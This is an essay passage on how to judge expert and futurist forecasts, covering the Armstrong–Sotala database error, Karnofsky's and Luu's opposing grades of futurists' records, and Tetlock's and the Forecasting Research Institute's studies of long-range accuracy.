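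Armstrong and colleagues suggest that experts can do better by breaking the problem down, or by designing a simple model and using its prediction. They also distinguish goals that need only hard work and money from goals that need a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, and asked how anyone would predict when someone would solve it. Alpöge used Claude to produce a proof in November 2026.

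To choose between experts who disagree, they recommend looking for a good track record and a willingness to make unambiguous predictions that could prove false. They doubt this will settle many disputes, because the listener's judgement of an expert's qualities is itself subjective.

Armstrong and colleagues' history of AI includes a case where people with the usual signs of reliable expertise were wrong and a critic who lacked them was right. In 1955 four computing pioneers, including Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Some of them had built working computers, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in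 the field, attacked its optimism in *Alchemy and AI*, a combative paper for RAND. He predicted that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties and that computers would fail to handle ambiguous language. His predictions held for decades. Armstrong and colleagues picked famous cases, so the episode shows that the usual signs can fail but not how often they do.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

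In that work Armstrong and colleagues also used a database that two researchers had assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. It held 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for its development. The predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even after Armstrong and colleagues excluded those beyond 2100. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Such a date can be checked, but the forecaster gets no feedback on it for most of a career, so giving one is a weaker sign of understanding than predicting something due in two years.

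Armstrong and colleagues also reported that experts and non-experts had made much the same predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Even if true, this would not have shown that the two groups were equally accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived and nobody could yet have confirmed any of the predicted dates.

The finding resulted from a classification error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala, who first published the comparison in 2012, apparently treated the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert,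 and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then compared four groups from the same database. One group, AGI researchers, works specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
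|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. AGI researchers may expect AI soon because they know more about it, or people who already expect AI soon may choose to work on AGI. Both explanations fit the table, so a listener can't use it to decide which group to trust.

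### "Fine" or hopeless

Once the dates an expert predicted have passed, a listener can check how often the expert was right. Two assessments of well-known futurists' track records came out within three months of each other and reached opposite conclusions.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) examined whether thoughtful people are generally bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so a favorable verdict on past futurists suited his case. At his request, the consultancy Arb Research searched 475 works of non-fiction by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and graded the predictions in them. The table shows the results for horizons of thirty years or more, and its last two columns show how far the ambiguous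 cases could move each score.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without the ambiguous | If those all failed | If those all succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and called their overall record "fine". He admitted that there was no clear numerical standard for "fine".

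Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded predictions much more harshly in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and rated Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10%. He called even this grading generous because it gave credit for predictions that came true for reasons the futurist had not foreseen.

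Kurzweil's scores show how much an expert's record depends on the method used to score it. By his own count, he was right 86% of the time. Armstrong's volunteers gave his predictions for 2009 a score of 42%, or 27% without the "weakly true" ones. Luu gave him 7% on a list of predictions from Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as proof of the 86%. The lists differ, so the scores don't strictly contradict one another, but a reader's impression of his accuracy would vary greatly depending on which score they saw.

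Vague predictions cause part of the spread. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong because Heinlein had just described an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon and seemed to mean travel for everyone. Without that context, the prediction would count as having come true in 1961. Gavin Leech, who runs Arb, recalls often smirking at a claim and then realising that it had come true under another name. Luu couldn't score the futurists Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt because most of their predictions were too vague, so they have no percentage like Kaku's.

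Luu also graded nine predictions that Steve Yegge, a programmer, made in 2004. Judged as written, four and a half were right, or 50%. When Luu gave the credit futurists often receive for getting the direction right, Yegge scored between seven and eight, or 78% to 89%. Changing the grading rule therefore raised his score by about as much as the difference between a mediocre forecaster and an excellent one.

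The difficulty of the predictions affects an expert's score at least as much. Suppose someone is right about 80% of easy predictions and 5% of hard ones. They would score about 42% on a list with equal numbers of each, but only about 9% on a list where one prediction in twenty is easy. Heinlein's correct predictions include an easy one, that nobody would invent time travel. Among Luu's examples from Kurzweil is the much harder prediction of unlimited life expectancy by 2011.

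Arb tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). On the easier predictions, rated 1 to 3, Asimov and Heinlein each got 42% right and Clarke got 45%. On the harder ones, Asimov got 48% and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got one right out of seventeen. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the harder predictions, but the numbers are small, with 21 resolved predictions for Asimov and 24 for Clarke. The raters were also guessing, decades later, what had seemed surprising at the time, and a prediction can look more far-sighted to someone who knows it came true.

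Karnofsky distinguishes forecasters who were overconfident from forecasters who had nothing worthwhile to say. Kahn and Wiener were right about 45% of the time while sounding about 90% sure. That record is a good reason to ignore their confidence, but a planner could still have used their list of predictions.

Luu's best evidence against the futurists is how they responded when their predictions failed. By his account, Kurzweil moved his date for unlimited life expectancy from 2011 to 2029 between 2001 and 2016, a delay of more than a year per year, without changing his method. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s", and later denied ever having made predictions. Yegge, by contrast, thought that people had graded him too generously. A listener can see how an expert responds within a few years of a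 failed prediction, even when the expert's main forecast is decades from its date.

Some of the people Luu most admires would have failed the original argument's test, because they made no checkable forecasts. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, by Bill Gates and others, foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. The memos gave no concrete predictions with dates, so Luu couldn't score them as he had scored the futurists, but he rated their picture of the future about as highly as Yegge's. They are a weak counterexample to the claim that understanding brings checkable forecasts with it, because Luu judged them loosely and in hindsight, which is also how futurists get high scores. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive, did make a checkable prediction, but he was wrong when he said the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant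 market share.

A perfect record can be uninformative too. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. Someone who bets this way is worth listening to about what won't happen, but will never predict a large change early.

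### From accuracy next year to accuracy in 2050

The most practical way to judge long-range forecasters would be to score their short-range forecasts and assume that the skill carries over. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists as an open question whether people who are well calibrated over short and medium horizons are also well calibrated over long ones. Two studies have since provided some evidence on this question.

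Tetlock's early study of political experts included a few questions with much longer horizons than the rest. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change in 40 cases. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

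The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. Specialists were people who had made the subject a large part of their careers or, in 1997, had written about it.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
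| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than non-specialists at every horizon. They gave the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average chance of 72%, while non-specialists gave them 52%. They also gave lower chances than non-specialists to the countries that didn't, so they were not simply more alarmist. On borders, specialists had no advantage at five years or at 25, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

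There is less evidence that an early lead lasts than the table suggests. Only three countries changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The five-year scores include a single success, Pakistan in the 1997 round, and the same test counts again at 10 and 25 years. Anyone who gave Pakistan a high chance by 2002 was therefore bound to score well on Pakistan for 2022 too. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from so little data.

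A single event could have reversed the two groups' reputations. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score for their 10- and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the hundred years to 2097, 40% and 42%, so knowing which had the better record doesn't help anyone choose a figure for that period.

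The second study is larger but has only short-range results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examines a contest held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views, and the experts remained more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

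By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did worse than two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but not enough to show that it beat the trend rule.

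Experts and superforecasters had equal scores overall, but experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad gold medal, experts had given the actual results an average chance of 25%, compared with 10% for superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will seem insightful about AI even if they are naive about hydrogen, so a person who knew only an expert's record on AI could easily mistake optimism for understanding.

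The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This shows that the accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future about as much as the inaccurate ones, so a listener who trusts only people with good records still has to choose among them. It doesn't show that short-range skill fails to carry over, because nobody will know until 2100 whose long-range estimates were good. Also, 38 questions give only a very rough ranking of 169 people, which would hide any weak relationship.

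More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', while a no would be only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'.
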